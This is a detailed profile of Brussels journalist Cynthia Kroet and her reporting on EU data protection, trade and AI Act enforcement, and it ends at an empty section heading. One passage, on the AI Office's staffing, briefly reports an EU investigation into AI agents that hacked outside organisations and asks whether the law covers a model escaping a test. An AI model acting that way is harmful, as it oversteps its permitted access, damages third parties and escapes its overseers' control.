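# Cynthia Kroet: career and reporting on European technology policy

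## Career: employers, dates and subjects covered

Cynthia Kroet is a Dutch journalist in Brussels who reports on European Union (EU) law and policy. Since 1 December 2025 she has been Chief Trade Correspondent at MLex, a subscription news service about regulation, where she also leads the reporters who cover trade and energy. Her first Brussels jobs were at the newspaper European Voice and its successor, Politico Europe. She wrote about technology policy during an earlier period at MLex, from 2018 to 2022. She then worked for a consultancy, FTI Consulting, before returning to technology policy at the broadcaster Euronews, where she covered the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence.

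The fullest outline of Kroet's career comes from her present employer, MLex. Its *Editorial Team* page gives her posts and subjects, and Roush (2025), in *MLex hires Kroet as chief trade correspondent*, reproduced the memo that announced her return to the staff. Kait Bolongaro, then MLex's managing editor for Europe, wrote the memo. (Roush has "Bolangaro"; the spelling here follows the *Senior Editor* page of The Capitol Forum, Bolongaro's next employer.) Both accounts are good evidence for Kroet's job titles but weaker evidence for the compliments. Bolongaro calls her one of the most respected regulatory journalists in Brussels, but memos welcoming a colleague back tend to include such praise.

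Much of Kroet's work follows proposals through the EU's institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes nearly all EU laws and enforces some of them. The directly elected European Parliament amends the proposals and votes on them, and most laws also need the agreement of the Council, where ministers from the national governments sit. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it in 2024. It entered into force that August, with its duties starting in stages. The act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses outright and sets strict duties for high-risk systems, whose use it treats as a serious risk to safety or rights, such as software that screens job applicants. Separate rules cover the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, like the models behind ChatGPT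 and Gemini. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises those rules.

### Education, Dutch media and Politico Europe

Kroet has a bachelor's degree in European Studies from The Hague University of Applied Sciences and a master's in Journalism and New Media from Leiden University, according to the memo that Roush reproduced. She speaks Dutch, English, German and French. She began her career in journalism at the public broadcaster VPRO and other media outlets in the Netherlands, according to MLex, which gives no dates.

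Kroet moved to Brussels around 2013 or 2014. In a December 2025 memo, Bolongaro wrote that she had built her reputation over twelve years, which suggests 2013. MLex says she spent four years at Politico Europe, including her time at European Voice, and joined MLex in 2018, which suggests about 2014. On either date, she was at European Voice shortly before it disappeared.

European Voice was an English-language newspaper about EU affairs that belonged to The Economist until 2013, when Shéhérazade Semsar-de Boisséson, the founder of a Paris events company, bought it. On 10 December 2014, the American political news organisation Politico and the German publisher Axel Springer bought it as equal partners in a joint venture to start a European edition of Politico. In a memo to staff published by Poynter (2014), Politico's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, described European Voice as a would-be competitor.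 He valued its journalists and its subscribers in the European Parliament, which a newcomer to Brussels would otherwise have needed time to acquire. He told staff that the European Voice name would "go away" in early 2015.

The new owners rebranded its print and digital editions as Politico, the trade site Journalism.co.uk reported in *Politico to launch European edition in spring 2015*. They also planned to hire more than 30 journalists across Europe. The business combined a free website and a weekly newspaper with conferences and a paid subscription service, Politico Pro. John Harris, Politico's editor-in-chief, wanted a large newsroom in Brussels and smaller ones in selected capitals because he thought national politics shapes what happens in Brussels. Politico Europe began publishing in April 2015, and Kroet stayed on after the rebrand.

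MLex lists her subjects in those years as transport policy, EU politics and Dutch politics, but not technology. The articles that are easiest to trace are mostly about EU politics in a broad sense. European Sources Online, a Cardiff University service that indexes writing about the EU, lists nine of her Politico articles from October 2015 to November 2016. The oldest, written with Janosch Delcker, was about a protest by more than 150,000 people against a planned EU-US trade deal. In March 2016 she reported on the death of a gunman in an anti-terror raid in Brussels, and in April on the Danish People's Party's wish for a referendum on the EU. Several of the later articles are about migration, including one from 8 November 2016 on the Hungarian parliament's rejection of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán's proposed constitutional amendment on the subject.

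These headlines are those of a general news reporter, with subjects including a truce in Nagorno-Karabakh, a new head of the UN refugee agency and the fall of a Latvian prime minister. None concerns transport, but that is no reason to doubt MLex's account. Nine articles in thirteen months can only be a small selection of a daily news reporter's work, and an index of EU affairs would be more likely to include a border dispute than a rule on lorry drivers.

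Kroet's portfolio page, *Cynthia Kroet*, includes two longer articles from 2017. The first, from 6 June, was about Ayaan Hirsi Ali, the former Dutch politician and critic of Islam. It opened with her departure from the Netherlands a decade earlier, around the time a former colleague, Geert Wilders, was starting a far-right party. The second, from 23 August, was about Belgian politicians who hold paid posts on the side, after a scandal over such posts had forced one of the country's major parties from power. It began with Christophe Van Gheluwe, a Brussels IT expert who was not surprised by the revelations. Both articles told a story of national politics through one person for readers in other countries, unlike the technical reporting Kroet did next.

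### MLex and FTI Consulting

Kroet joined MLex in 2018 and left in 2022. In a memo, Bolongaro put Kroet's time there at "nearly five years", which fits if she arrived early in 2018 and left late in 2022. She now covered technology policy, and the articles on her portfolio page from this period are about data protection, telecoms and the EU's first plans for AI rules.

The change of employer also meant a change of readers. A regulatory news service covers regulators, courts and lawmaking for people whose work depends on them. LexisNexis' *Why MLex?*, a sales page, offers subscribers email news alerts, analysis by specialist reporters, and "Portfolios", which collect material for deeper research on a subject. A profile of MLex on an OECD events site lists law firms, corporations, consultancies and regulators as customers. LexisNexis says 94% of the world's 50 largest law firms use the service.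 That figure comes from the seller, but lawyers are plainly the core of the market. The sales pitch to them is that they can act on news before it reaches the general press, and warn a client about an investigation or a draft law in time to respond. An article for such readers can assume they know what a data-protection authority is, but it has to explain which companies a decision affects, what it may cost them and what the regulator is likely to do next.

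After MLex, Kroet left journalism for a time and joined FTI Consulting, an American firm that advises companies on disputes, crises and communications. Her title was Director for Technology, Media and Telecom, according to the memo that Roush reproduced. Neither the memo nor MLex's staff page dates the job, but MLex lists her jobs in reverse chronological order and places this one between Euronews and her earlier years at MLex, so she started no earlier than 2022.

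The firm's Brussels technology team works in public affairs, advising clients on how to deal with lawmakers and officials and how to put their case. FTI Consulting's *Director*, an advertisement for a post of the same rank in that team, gives a fair idea of the work, although Kroet's own duties may have differed. A director manages several client accounts from day to day and gives strategic advice on policy and communications. The firm helps those clients build relationships with policymakers, interest groups, industry and the media. The director also looks for new clients, prepares pitches and manages junior colleagues. Knowledge of policy on AI, data, cybersecurity, media and online platforms is an advantage. These subjects are close to those a technology reporter at MLex covers, although the experience required is in a consultancy, company, trade body or public institution, and the advertisement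 does not mention newsrooms. FTI Consulting (2026) described a more senior post in similar terms when it hired the public-affairs specialist Claire Dilé to advise telecoms, media and technology clients in Brussels on EU regulation.

### Euronews

Kroet returned to reporting at Euronews, a multilingual European television channel and news site. According to MLex, she was a senior policy reporter in Brussels and led the technology team; Kroet gives her title as Senior EU Policy Reporter, Technology. Neither MLex nor Kroet gives a start date, but she was there by 2024, when she covered the adoption of the AI Act.

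Her work at Euronews covered similar subjects to her first period at MLex, but for the general public, so an article about a Commission decision has to explain what was decided and why it matters outside Brussels. The headlines on her author page in the Spanish edition, Euronews' *Cynthia Kroet*, include record spending on lobbying by technology companies, the possibility that ChatGPT might face the EU's strictest rules, and a court ruling that the fashion retailer Zalando must comply with the Digital Services Act, the EU law on the duties of online platforms and search engines. Several concern friction with the United States over the EU's digital laws, a dispute in which technology policy and trade policy are hard to separate. She also still covered Dutch politics, with one headline reporting that Wilders's party was leading the polls in the Netherlands.

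Kroet returned to MLex in December 2025, according to its staff page and the memo, and MLex has published her articles throughout 2026. Her portfolio page is out of date and still lists Euronews as her employer.

### The return to MLex and the trade beat

The memo is dated 1 December 2025, the day she started. Bolongaro appointed Kroet Chief Trade Correspondent and also gave her the job of guiding the reporters on the trade and energy teams. The memo cites her editorial judgement and knowledge of EU policymaking as reasons for the appointment, but does not mention a record in trade reporting. She seems to have done little of it before then, apart from occasional pieces such as the one on the 2015 protest.

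MLex sells its trade coverage to lawmakers, officials and advisers whose clients are affected by trade agreements and disputes, according to its *Stay informed of developments in trade & investment*. Kroet covered trade for MLex in the spring of 2026. On 26 March, she and Oscar Pandiello reported that the European Parliament had approved its position on a trade deal with the United States, after members had delayed it several times. On 31 March, she asked whether talks on reforming the World Trade Organization could make progress in May, after a meeting of ministers had ended without conclusions. Her 2 April article on the Commission's economic security strategy was closer to her old subject, because EU countries were asking how to exchange sensitive data safely.

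Much of Kroet's reporting that autumn concerned China. On 23 October she reported that Irish minister Helen McEntee thought the EU's agreement with China on hybrid vehicle exports could open the way to negotiations on other industrial sectors. On 26 October she covered a planned EU law that would require companies to diversify their sources of key supplies away from countries such as China. Some large businesses and industry groups had warned that the law could raise their costs. MLex published both pieces, as well as her analysis of an EU court ruling on electric bicycles. The ruling may allow national customs authorities to pursue companies that assemble products in Europe from imported parts and claim unpaid duties from them.

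Her 11 November article on the Industrial Accelerator Act, a proposed EU law to support European industry, is closer to her earlier technology reporting. She wrote that members of the European Parliament had reportedly not settled the main political questions, although a committee vote was planned for 1 December. Reporters covering the AI Act before its adoption also had to track which questions remained open, who was holding out and how much time was left.

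MLex publishes news under the heading "Insight" and analysis under "Comment", and Kroet writes for both. On 23 October, for example, she reported as news that the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said the plastics sector was the closest to new safeguards, which are temporary limits on imports that a country may impose when a surge in them harms its own producers. On 10 November she wrote a "Comment" article on the EU's safeguard investigation into PET, the plastic used in drinks bottles, and related chemicals. In it she gave her own assessment that restrictions could create tension with trading partners other than China and raise costs for European businesses that rely on the imports.

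## Technology reporting at MLex, 2018 to 2022

The eight MLex articles in Kroet's portfolio date from 2019 and 2020, the middle of her first period there. MLex keeps most of its work behind a paywall, but five of the eight are free to read in full. They cover AI ethics, Huawei, a Japanese data proposal, direct marketing in Finland and the GDPR's second anniversary. Only the opening lines are public for the other three, which cover a fine for the dating platform Twoo, Covid-19 customer registers and the Commission's digital plans. Kroet chose the eight articles from nearly five years' work, so they are a small and presumably flattering sample.

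The portfolio is also the main evidence that she wrote these articles. Four of the five full texts have no byline, and the fifth names only a colleague, Matthew Newman. The portfolio's dates for the four without bylines are one to sixteen days later than MLex's.

### Data protection

Four of the articles concern the GDPR. National regulators enforce it and can fine a company up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. By 2020, lawyers knew those limits well but knew much less about how regulators would apply them.

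The Twoo article was about a Belgian fine of 50,000 euros. The country's data-protection authority had announced the fine without naming the company, describing it only as a "global social network". A day later MLex identified Twoo and its owner, Match Group, the company behind Tinder. Twoo's name is still missing from the entry for the case, *Social Media Provider*, in Enforcement Tracker, a database of GDPR fines.

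Twoo was fined over its "Invite a Friend" feature, which let users upload address books from other apps and send invitations to people who had never joined. Twoo had no legal basis for handling those people's data, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2020). IAPP's *Tell a friend but only with your friend's consent*, a commentary for privacy professionals, treats the decision as important despite the small fine, because a platform can hardly get consent from people it may not yet contact. The fine was not small by Belgian standards, however. MLex's *Belgian DPA issued EUR885,000 in fines in 2020* (2021) reports that the authority issued 19 fines that year, worth 885,000 euros in total. Google accounted for 600,000 euros of that, and the remaining fines averaged about 16,000 euros.

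Kroet's article on Covid-19 registers dealt with much smaller businesses. Many German states had added special rules for restaurants and bars as the lockdown eased, according to Freshfields' *No personal data, no food*, and owners who had to record customers' details were now holding personal data. Kroet reported that regulators in Germany, Belgium and the UK were watching these businesses closely. The regulators mainly wanted to give advice and had not fined anyone, but a customer's complaint could lead to an audit.

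In *Big Tech might see more enforcement action as EU's GDPR turns two*, Newman (2020) warned American technology firms to prepare for closer enforcement "in the months ahead". According to MLex, he had been spokesman for the EU's justice commissioner and helped launch the Commission's data-protection proposal in 2012. Kroet's contribution is unclear, but the article covers enforcement in about ten countries, so she may well have been one of several contributors.

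The forecast was based on news from Ireland, where many American technology companies have their EU base. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU establishment leads a cross-border investigation and then consults its counterparts in other countries. On 22 May 2020, three days before the article appeared, the Irish regulator had sent its counterparts a draft decision on Twitter, the first time a case against a large American technology company had got that far. The regulator had 23 investigations open. The Austrian campaign group Noyb objected that Ireland had received about 10,000 complaints in two years without fining any private company. Tine Larsen, the head of Luxembourg's regulator, defended the slow pace, saying that companies would appeal and that a regulator could lose its case over a procedural mistake.

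Newman was right about the direction, but the large fines took longer than a few months. Ireland fined Twitter only 450,000 euros that December. By January 2026, Ireland's GDPR fines totaled 4.04 billion euros, the highest in Europe, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). France was second with 1.1 billion.

*Companies' direct-marketing practices scrutinized by Finnish data-protection authority* (4 February 2020) is the clearest example of how Kroet built a story for MLex's readers. It relies almost entirely on a telephone interview with Anu Talus, Finland's deputy data-protection ombudsman. Talus disclosed that her office was investigating several direct-marketing cases, which were mainly about consent. Finland had not yet fined anyone under the GDPR, but Talus said fines were "an option" in some of the open cases.

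Kroet also reported that offenders had until then received reprimands, among them the finance firm Svea Ekonomi, over the data it used to assess creditworthiness. The ombudsman and both deputies would have to agree to any fine. Data-protection cases had risen from about 3,800 three years earlier to about 10,000 in 2019, but the office could still open audits on its own initiative. Talus saw no reason to amend the GDPR, and the EU's institutions had still not agreed on a separate bill on electronic privacy.

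A lawyer with a client that advertised in Finland could have used the article the same day to check the client's records of consent and whether it honoured requests to stop. The lawyer could also have warned the client that a reprimand was no longer the worst likely outcome and that no imminent change in the law would help. But Kroet quoted no company or complainant, so the claim that most businesses had adapted well to the GDPR comes only from the regulator.

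The warning proved sound within months. On 22 May 2020 Finland fined the postal company Posti 100,000 euros after complaints about direct marketing, according to Enforcement Tracker's *Posti Group Oyj*. The breaches concerned people's rights and the information they received, not consent. MLex's *ACC Consulting Varsinais-Suomelle fined for GDPR breach in Finland* (2020) reported a 7,000 euro fine that did involve consent. That company had sent marketing messages without permission and failed to respect people's right to object. Talus had named neither company, so these may not have been the cases she had in mind.

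### Telecoms and data flows

In the spring of 2019 Kroet wrote about whether Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, could help build Europe's 5G mobile networks. The EU had not yet settled its position, but the United States and Australia had already barred the company. MLex's *Huawei's EU obstacles stem from regulatory uncertainty back home* (2019), from 23 April, traced Huawei's difficulties to China's Cybersecurity Law of 2017. China had still not defined the "important data" that companies would have to store at home, or settled whether the rule covered their activities abroad. In EU regulators' worst-case scenario, Huawei would have to collect data on European users and send it to China.

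Kroet reported the regulators' concern with the words "MLex understands", a phrasing news services use for information from unnamed sources. Her other information came from public remarks and companies. Deutsche Telekom told MLex that it was reconsidering its procurement strategy, and the mobile operators' association GSMA urged the EU not to hinder operators' 5G plans. The practical information for suppliers and operators was the timetable, which called for national risk assessments by 30 June 2019 and a decision on further action only by late 2020.

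The headline overstates the importance of the Chinese law. The article also mentions China's domestic surveillance and long-standing accusations that its companies steal intellectual property, and clearer guidelines from Beijing would have resolved neither concern. The EU did not wait for those guidelines. In January 2020 it agreed its own, which stopped short of a ban despite threats from the Trump administration, as Chrysoloras and Drozdiak (2020) reported in *Europe opts against an outright Huawei ban*. Six years later, only 13 of the 27 member states had taken concrete measures against Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE, according to a Euronews count cited in The Next Web's *Brussels reissues its Huawei warning, six years on*. In January 2026, Bertuzzi and Newman (2026) reported for MLex that the Commission was arguing internally over a mandatory phase-out.

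The other article, *US-EU-Japan data flows could be eased further under Japanese proposal* (MLex, 2019), was a short exclusive published on 18 March 2019 and based on documents for a forthcoming EU-Japan summit. According to the documents, Japan would propose a "data security" pact with the EU and the United States, but the EU had reservations and wanted more clarity before it opened talks. The EU already had separate arrangements with both countries. An agreement called Privacy Shield covered the United States, and in January the EU had adopted an adequacy decision on Japan, which lets companies in Europe send personal data there without further authorisation (EDPS, 2024).

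Kroet made clear how little the documents contained. They gave no date for the summit and no details of the pact, and she wrote that Japan would announce the plan at June's G20 meeting in Osaka only if all went well. A company could not have changed its contracts based on her report, but it could have started asking officials questions before its competitors did. Later events did not follow the plan. The EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield in July 2020, and the EU and Japan later negotiated a bilateral data-flow deal, which they concluded in principle in October 2023.

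### AI rules

Kroet's most ambitious article in the portfolio is *Europe effort to enact ethical AI rules could lay groundwork*, published by MLex on 12 August 2019. Many technology companies had written their own ethics guidelines for AI, and Kroet asked whether such voluntary rules would become "cold, hard law" and, if so, whether the rest of the world would follow Europe.

At that date the EU had no law specifically about AI, only guidelines. In June 2018 the Commission had set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI to write ethics guidelines and recommendations on policy and investment, according to *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019) by Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group's work. The group published a draft in December 2018 and, after a consultation, the final version on 8 April 2019, according to Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working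 Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines called for human oversight, transparency and technical robustness, among other things. They were not binding and explicitly left legal questions aside, as Larsson's *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines* points out.

Kroet reported that only four of the group's 52 members were ethicists and that about 300 companies were testing the principles in practice. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the group, told MLex that the guidelines were the best in existence but that industry had shaped them heavily. He had wanted red lines against uses such as autonomous weapons and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). He thought companies had instead gained the appearance of ethics in return for deliberately vague commitments. Molavi Vasse'i (2019) made a similar case that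 November in *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, a reply to Smuha that called the guidelines a "procrastination" of effective law enforcement.

A law seemed likely because Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, had promised to propose AI legislation within her first 100 days. The article said to expect the proposal by February 2020. Others were also pressing for binding rules. Covington's *European Parliamentary Research Service Issues a Briefing Paper* (2019) lists calls that year for common rules on transparency, assessments of AI's effect on fundamental rights and a legal framework for facial recognition.

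On the second question, the article based its argument on the GDPR. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the New York think tank Data & Society, told MLex that it is highly inefficient for a company to run completely different systems for Europe and the United States. Large firms therefore tend to build for the strictest rules they face, and some of the protection spreads to other markets. Metcalf cautioned that a company able to do the right thing will not necessarily do it.

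Most of the other evidence in the article counts against a global standard, so the "could" in the headline is an important qualification. Metzinger was pessimistic about a substantial agreement. Melissa Fai, a technology lawyer in Sydney, thought anything beyond high-level principles would be very hard to achieve, and the debate in South Korea was mostly domestic. In May, 42 countries had adopted AI principles from the OECD, but these were so general that hardly anyone could object. The article was probably a joint effort by several MLex offices, since it includes interviews from New York, Sydney and Seoul, and this would suit subscribers whose clients operate in all those places.

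Five months later the Commission had still not published a plan. On 16 January 2020 Kroet reported that telecoms operators and technology companies expected its first digital proposals, including rules on AI, within weeks. They were also waiting for decisions on bills left over from the previous Commission. The ethics guidelines were still the main EU text on AI. Commissioners Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton outlined their plans to the European Parliament on 27 and 28 January, as Agence Europe's *Margrethe Vestager and Thierry Breton give a taste of their plans* records.

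The companies Kroet wrote about got the Commission's plan in February 2020 as a white paper, which sets out policy ideas for consultation and has no legal force. The Commission suggested mandatory requirements for high-risk uses of AI and a voluntary labelling scheme for the rest. The August 2019 article had given the correct month but wrongly described the document as a bill, which came more than a year later.

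The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The bill built on the white paper and set out four levels of risk, according to Cullen International's *AI regulation analysis of the European Commission proposal for a legal framework* (2021). It included bans and strict duties for high-risk systems, while providers of certain low-risk systems would face transparency rules or could choose to follow the high-risk rules, according to the Library of Congress's *European Union* (2021).

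The answer to the 2019 question was yes for the riskiest systems and no for most others. Human oversight, transparency and robustness, which the expert group had recommended to everyone, became proposed legal duties for high-risk systems. Burri, in *The New Regulation of the European Union on Artificial Intelligence*, describes this as "fuzzy ethics" passing into domestic law. The charge of procrastination is therefore only half right, because the guidelines delayed a law but also supplied some of its content. The proposal included one of Metzinger's red lines, a ban on social scoring by public authorities, but it did nothing about autonomous weapons because it did not cover military AI.

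The proposal applied to systems sold or used in the EU, so foreign companies would have to comply there. Whether they would also follow the rules elsewhere, creating the hoped-for global standard, depended on the incentives Metcalf had described.

No article by Kroet about the April 2021 proposal is publicly traceable. Her portfolio has none, and the MLex articles in it appear to stop in 2020. She covered technology policy at MLex until 2022, so she may well have written about the proposal for subscribers.

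## Reporting on the AI Act's adoption and the AI Office, 2024

### The vote in the European Parliament

The European Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, almost three years after the Commission proposed it, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions (Agence Europe, 2024). Kroet covered the vote for Euronews the same day in *Lawmakers approve AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2024), under a byline she shared with the newsroom.

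Kroet briefly summed up the law, mentioning its four risk categories and the strict rules that high-risk systems must meet before they enter the EU market. The rules for general-purpose AI models would apply one year after the law entered into force, and those for high-risk systems after three years. National authorities, supported by the AI Office, would oversee companies. The Commission told Euronews that each country had 12 months to name its authority.

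Kroet reported that the law ranks AI by risk, but she did not name the four categories or give an example of a high-risk system. She gave more space to reactions. Brando Benifei, who had led the Parliament's work on the law with Dragoş Tudorache, called it "a historic day". Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the trade association DigitalEurope worried that red tape would hold back European companies. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC thought the law should have gone further, but her priority was that governments give regulators the resources to enforce it. Kroet spent much of the year reporting on whether governments would provide those resources.

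The dates in the article were less reliable. Kroet expected the law to enter into force in May, but ministers approved it only on 21 May and it entered into force on 1 August. Her forecast was reasonable in March, but she did not update it consistently. In two articles in late May she changed the expected entry into force to June but still wrote that the bans would apply in November and the general-purpose rules in May 2025, although both dates depended on when the law entered into force. By 29 May the Commission expected that to happen by the end of July, according to its press release, *Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership* (2024). The old dates may have remained because reporters often reuse background paragraphs from earlier articles.

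Kroet's three-year deadline for high-risk systems was also too simple. The European Commission later explained that some of those duties were due in August 2026 and others in August 2027, so some companies had a year less than her readers would have thought. A 2026 amendment moved the two dates to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

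### The search for a head of the AI Office

The Commission published its decision to create the AI Office on 24 January 2024 (Munch, 2024, *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*). Two months later, the office was recruiting technical and policy staff but had no head. Kroet reported on 20 March in *Commission to look for head of AI Office only when law is fully approved* (2024) that the selection of a head would start only after the law's final approval, probably in May.

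Her main source was an unnamed Commission spokesperson, who said two existing policy units were doing the office's work under their current managers until the law was adopted. Kroet also mentioned two possible candidates, Tudorache and Lucilla Sioli, the Commission's director for AI and digital industry. She wrote only that their names were "circulating", so readers could not tell whether this came from someone involved in the decision or from Brussels gossip.

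Her next article on the subject, *Clarity on head of AI Office likely after summer* (2024), appeared on 23 May, two days after the ministers' approval. Unnamed "EU officials" had told Euronews that clarity might come only after the summer, because the College of Commissioners, the body made up of all the Commission's members, first had to approve the reorganisation. The headline used "likely" instead of "might". Kroet also quoted Sioli, who had told a business conference on 15 May that there would be an official communication "in the next couple of weeks". Kroet added that the European elections in early June could cause delays.

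Sioli had correctly forecast the date. On 29 May, exactly two weeks after the conference, the Commission announced that she would lead the office and that the new structure would take effect on 16 June. Kroet reported the announcement in *AI Office set-up announced, Lucilla Sioli to be in charge* (2024), writing that the approval had come sooner than expected, "contrary to previous claims, including from Sioli herself".

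Pointing out the discrepancy was right, but the wording was harsh on Sioli. Unnamed officials in Kroet's article had forecast the delay until after the summer, and the only timetable she had quoted from Sioli was accurate. Sioli may have been more cautious elsewhere.

The officials may have been right about the procedure, since the College did have to approve the reorganisation, but that requirement did not show how quickly the people in charge intended to act. Because Kroet did not say where the officials worked, readers could not judge how much they knew about the timing. Sioli was a named official close to the process, and her remark deserved more prominence than it got. There was still a case for caution, because she was also a candidate for the job and Commission timetables often slip.

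The 20 March article proved more accurate because the spokesperson had described an order of events rather than promised a date. The Commission waited for the ministers' approval, but not for the law to appear in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Kroet's 23 May article had said the Commission would start looking for candidates once the law was published there. The Commission had little need to search, because the office was a reorganisation of an existing department and Sioli was already its director for AI.

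### The AI Office's powers and staff

The AI Office's leadership and size mattered because the Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, and companies such as OpenAI and Google answer to the office for theirs. National regulators supervise most other AI systems. The office also coordinates AI policy among the Commission's departments, EU agencies and the 27 member states.

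The AI Office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as a sequence. The office can first require a provider to hand over technical documentation and information about its training data. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with help from independent experts and access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the provider to correct the problem, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, and up to 1% or 7.5 million euros for withholding information or access.

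All of this takes people who can read the documentation, test a model and argue with the company's engineers and lawyers. An office without them would have to rely largely on what the companies chose to disclose. In her 29 May article, Kroet reported that the office would employ 140 people, about 80 of whom it still had to recruit.

Recruitment was slow at first. In December 2024 the AI Office had about 85 staff, only about 30 of them working on implementing the AI Act, according to *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024). Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the law, was campaigning for more than 200 staff. He pointed out that the UK's AI Safety Institute seemed to have over 150 people and no law to enforce. A year after its launch the AI Office had more than 100 experts, according to *The European AI Office* (data.europa.eu, 2025).

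It took the office until 2026 to reach the size Kroet had reported. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that year that it had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That August the office advertised another 40 posts, De Biase (2026) reported in *L'AI Office si rafforza*.

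Voss was still dissatisfied in the autumn, saying enforcement was "not on the level" he would like (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that by October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Staffing made the investigation difficult, as did uncertainty over whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes from a test before its release.

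### National regulators and technical standards

Late in 2024 Kroet interviewed regulators in Ireland and the Netherlands who might have to enforce the rest of the law. Each country has to designate at least two kinds of authority (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). A notifying authority oversees the bodies that check high-risk systems before sale, and a market surveillance authority polices systems already in use. Governments could choose which agencies to designate, and the Centre for European Reform (2024), a think tank, warned that some might pick data-protection agencies and others product-safety agencies, which could make enforcement as uneven as it had been under the GDPR.

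For *Irish privacy watchdog awaiting clarity from EU on AI regulation* (21 November 2024), Kroet spoke to Ireland's data protection commissioners, Des Hogan and Dale Sunderland, around the time of a conference in Brussels. Their office had to apply the GDPR to companies such as Meta, Google and X, which wanted to train AI models on Europeans' personal data. Ireland had asked the European Data Protection Board, the umbrella body for national regulators, for an opinion on how to do so. Ireland's next government would decide whether the office should also enforce the AI Act.

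Sunderland said the commissioners wanted to know, for example, whether personal data continues to exist inside a trained model. If it does, the GDPR can apply to the model itself as well as its training data. Hogan said companies were handling such questions differently, and the commissioners wanted one answer for all of Europe. Euronews reported that the board replied in December but left national regulators some leeway.

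Kroet used a similar method in her 2020 interview with Finland's deputy ombudsman, but this time she included the companies' side. Meta and other firms had complained in an open letter that Europe's regulatory environment was difficult. Hogan replied that the companies knew the regulator's position "very well" and that it sometimes had to go to court.

*Time's running out on AI standardisation process, Dutch watchdog warns*, published on 30 December 2024, covered the technical standards being written for the AI Act. The Act sets out many duties in general terms, and the standards turn them into specifications that a company can follow to demonstrate compliance. The Commission had asked the European standards organisations for these in May 2023. Sven Stevenson, who directs the supervision of algorithms at the Dutch data-protection authority, told Kroet that such work normally takes many years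 and that "time is starting to run out". His authority had about 20 people working on AI and expected to share that work with the Dutch regulator for digital infrastructure.

Stevenson was right about the standards. In April 2025 Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* that they would probably not be ready until 2026, and the Commission later cited the lack of standards as one reason to postpone the high-risk rules. Most countries also missed the August 2025 deadline to name their authorities. By June 2026 only nine of the 27 had designated both kinds of authority, 12 had done so in part and six had named none, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the law.

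### Writing for Euronews and for MLex

On 8 August 2024 Euronews and MLex covered a letter from technology trade associations asking for at least two more weeks for the AI Office's consultation on general-purpose AI, because it fell in the summer recess. The consultation, held partly to prepare the code of practice for providers, was due to close on 10 September.

MLex's *Trade associations call on EU Commission to extend response deadline* (2024) was a one-paragraph summary with the trade associations' letter attached for subscribers. In *Tech industry wants more time to reply to AI consultation* (2024), Kroet spent several paragraphs explaining what the consultation was for, when the law's main duties would apply and how companies could prepare through the AI Pact, a voluntary Commission scheme. Lobbyists could work from the letter alone, but readers who had never heard of the consultation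 needed this background. Kroet counted ten signatories, while MLex correctly counted eleven. EuroISPA confirmed in its *Joint Industry Request to Extend Deadline for Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Consultation* (2024) that it had signed alongside ten others.

MLex's item was the shorter of the two that day, but it was a notice about a document. The analysis Kroet contributed to MLex could be much longer, as in the 2019 article on AI ethics. Most of her Euronews reports on the AI Act run to a few hundred words and quote at most two or three people.

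Kroet's articles, including her interview with Stevenson, are also free to read, and the American trade site PYMNTS reused his remarks with credit to Euronews. MLex shows non-subscribers less than two sentences of *Dutch capacity to enforce EU's AI Act is in doubt*, its article about the authority where he works.

Kroet's AI articles mostly ran in Euronews Next, the site's technology section, but Euronews filed the report on the Parliament's vote under "Europe News", with its general political coverage. It labelled the 20 March and 29 May articles on the AI Office, and the Irish and Dutch interviews, "Tech News", a label it uses in Euronews Next. A colleague, Anna Desmarais, wrote the section's guide to the law's entry into force, *What should we expect as the EU's AI Act comes into force?* (2024).

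Kroet's guide for newcomers, *How the world is grappling with AI* (2024), appeared in Euronews Next on 19 May and compared seven international efforts to govern AI. She singled out the AI Act because it "is actual law", so companies that break it can face fines. The G7's code of conduct was voluntary, and the Council of Europe's new treaty would bind only countries that chose to join it. Although the guide was for newcomers, she wrote it "from the perspective of European businesses and policymakers", readers similar to MLex's. She also returned to her 2019 article's question of whether other countries would follow Europe. Audrey Plonk of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, was more confident than most of the people MLex had interviewed in 2019, predicting that "all democracies around the world will ultimately have an AI law".

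## Reporting on the AI code of practice and calls for delay, 2025

On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, ten weeks late and 23 days before the rules it explains began to apply. Kroet covered it for Euronews that day in *EU waiting for companies to sign delayed AI Code*. Her short article dealt with both the code, which most companies had not yet committed to signing, and a recent call by the heads of more than 40 European firms for a two-year pause in parts of the AI Act.

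### What the code contains

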